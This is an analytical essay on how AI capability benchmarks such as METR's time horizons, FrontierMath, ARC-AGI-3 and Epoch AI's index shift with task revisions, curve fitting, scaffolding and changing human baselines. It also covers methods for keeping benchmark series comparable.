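METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long people need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

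METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so two people who need two hours and eight hours give a task length of four hours. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

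where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, it is two hours if β is 1 and only 48 minutes if β is 0.6.

The unit is easy to understand and has no upper limit. But a horizon shows how long successful professionals took, and doesn't show what share of any population could do the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with people's success rates instead of using a fixed 50% target. If professionals have a 30% success rate on 16-hour tasks and a model has a 40% success rate, the model does better, but its 50% horizon is still below 16 hours. METR has given its data on human failures little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human times come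 from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and when a model solves most of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to show where that is. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the 12 hours literally.

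*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Even if these second-hand figures are exact, a reading of about 40 hours on the new suite can't simply continue a series that stood at 12 hours on the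 old one.

Another series measured in human working time gives a much lower figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon for this work was therefore probably no more than about three hours in October, less than a tenth of a working week.

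Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart dramatically overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The difference in level is real, but the choice of tasks explains it more simply than an error in the chart does. METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and mostly automatic to score, while OpenAI's come from the daily work of a research company, so an hour of human work does not represent the same difficulty in both. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

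OpenAI's growth rate is uncertain too, because its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The company makes this point, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If those were the only two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 30% to 60% would lift the average success rate from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

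### How revisions have changed the numbers

METR has also changed its suite before, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and altering 53 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). It remeasured only 14 of its 33 models, because companies had withdrawn some of the others and the rest would have needed different software or had never been near the frontier. The table shows five models' 50% horizons in minutes, before a further correction in March.

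| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old suite and 59-fold on the new one. Comparing the old GPT-4 figure with the new GPT-5 figure would give a 25-fold increase, which is wrong for both suites. The doubling time since 2023 is 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, but considers the improved suite worth the change in what it measures.

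The March correction removed a penalty on steep curves from METR's software. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had inflated their horizons. METR (2026) reports that removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The correction therefore also changed the estimated rate of growth.

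The same analysis found that a model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. When the analyst altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length. An ability level derived from the same kind of curve, as in ADeLe, could behave the same way.

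Growth rates seem to be more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the trend unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test one likely cause of such an error, which is that METR may have assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks. A claim that a system is above or below human level depends on the horizon itself, the less reliable figure.

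Benchmarks that report percentages have the same trouble. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in 2025 with 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version with 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 and failed the seven that were removed, its score would rise from 40% to 47% without it solving any more problems. That increase is far too small to explain the rise from about 5% at launch to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

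A score can also change with the software around the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. On the same day, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. Changing the software therefore moved the result from well below human level to almost equal to it. The foundation uses its standard software for like-for-like comparisons, which is the right choice for tracking scores over time, although the other score is a better guide to what a customer could achieve.

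Scores on Epoch AI's index change even when no one retests the models, because each new batch of data changes the fit for every model and benchmark. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.67 in a later one. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals about ten days of progress. It is also well within o1's 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7.

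The choice of models had a larger effect in METR's November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR attributed the difference to having included unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

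Rising values on such an index do not show what the models can do in a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### What would keep a series comparable

Most of these revisions corrected faults, so banning revisions would preserve known errors. Testers need a way to distinguish changes in the models from changes in the test.

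The most useful tool is a set of anchor items, like the shared items used to equate tests. Suppose a model scores 60% on a 100-item test. The testers keep 50 items, on which the model also scored 60%, and replace the other 50. If a newer model gets 80% of the retained items and 40% of the new ones, it is clearly stronger, even though its total score is also 60%. In the simplest version of item response theory, its ability is about one unit higher than the older model's, and the new items are about 1.8 units harder than the retained ones.

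Anchor items work only while models still get some of them wrong. A long series therefore needs a chain of test versions, each sharing items with the one before it, and the errors in linking them accumulate. If each link is uncertain by 0.2 of a level and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty over four links is 0.4 of a level.

Items that stay in use for years are also more likely to end up in training data. Testers should keep them private and compare them with fresh items at the same levels, since a sudden gain on the old items alone would suggest memorisation. But this comparison can't establish whether a model memorised the items. About 15% of METR's tasks were public, and leaving those out cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public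 tasks, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate.

A scale based on ratings needs a fixed rating model and a fixed version of the rubrics. *ADeLe v1.0* has version numbers for both its battery and its rubrics, but OpenAI can withdraw GPT-4o, which did the rating. If a successor rated every new item 0.3 of a level lower, each system would appear 0.3 of a level weaker on the new items. Having both models rate a shared set of items before the switch would reveal the difference. An open-weight model would be safer from the start because anyone can download and keep it. DeepSeek-V3 is one, and it agreed with the human raters almost as well as GPT-4o did. Romero and colleagues' estimates of world success rates would also need a fixed model and prompt.

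Adding levels at the top of a rubric also changes the old ones. If Zhou and colleagues' proposed extension moved the hardest third of the items now rated 5+ to level 6 or above, the remaining level-5 items would be easier on average. An old model's success rate at level 5 would rise even though its answers had not changed, so testers would have to recalculate every earlier profile.

Each result should also come with a record of which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how much computation it could use. When METR moved to different testing software, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The series should use one fixed setup throughout, and developers could separately report results from their best setup.

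Finally, testers have to rescore old models after a revision. If they have stored every answer, they can correct a faulty key or refit a curve years later without access to the model. But they have to run the old model on any new items, which METR could not do for some of its earliest models. Testers could avoid this problem by running models on the next version before the models become unavailable, and a few open-weight models could serve as permanent reference points.

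### When human performance changes

A norm-referenced scale can shift even when the test is fixed, because the population changes. Suppose that 40% of the world has an upper secondary education, and that 20% of those people can answer an item, compared with 2% of everyone else. The world success rate p is then 9.2%, which is level 1.04 on the scale L = −log_10(p). If the educated share grew to 50%, the success rate would rise to 11% and the level would fall to 0.96. If ageing then cut both groups' success rates by a tenth, the level would rise to 1.00.

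Shifts of this size are tiny compared with the progress of AI models, which went from the level of good school students to beyond level 5 within a few years. They matter more when a system is near the median, where 0.1 of a level covers a large share of the population, or when education changes some abilities much more than others.

Percentiles from ordinary psychological tests become outdated in the same way. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared successive models with human norms on tasks from a widely used adult intelligence test, and found that leading models scored above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century. At that rate, an average person today would have an IQ of 106 on 20-year-old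 norms, which is about the 66th percentile.

Economists handle a similar problem by reporting output both in current prices and in the prices of a fixed year. A scale for AI could likewise use a fixed population, such as everyone alive in 2025, to show how far systems have advanced, and the latest population to show how they compare with people now. Romero and colleagues specify a person sampled in 2025 in their prompt, so their estimates are already tied to a dated population.

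People's use of AI is harder to deal with, because it can affect the human data unnoticed. If 30% of the participants in an online study copied the questions into a chatbot that answers 90% correctly, and the rest scored 50% on their own, the human baseline would be 62%. Supervised testing would prevent this but would cost more. Regular use of AI may also change what people can do without it, either because they learn from it or because they practice less. Only repeated tests under the same conditions would show whether their unaided ability had risen or fallen.

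METR's unit is especially sensitive to changes in the tools people use. If AI tools let a professional finish an eight-hour task in four hours, timing people with those tools would halve the task's length, and a model's horizon would shrink even though the model had not changed. Banning AI tools during timing would keep the unit stable, but professionals who still work without them might become hard to find. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff.
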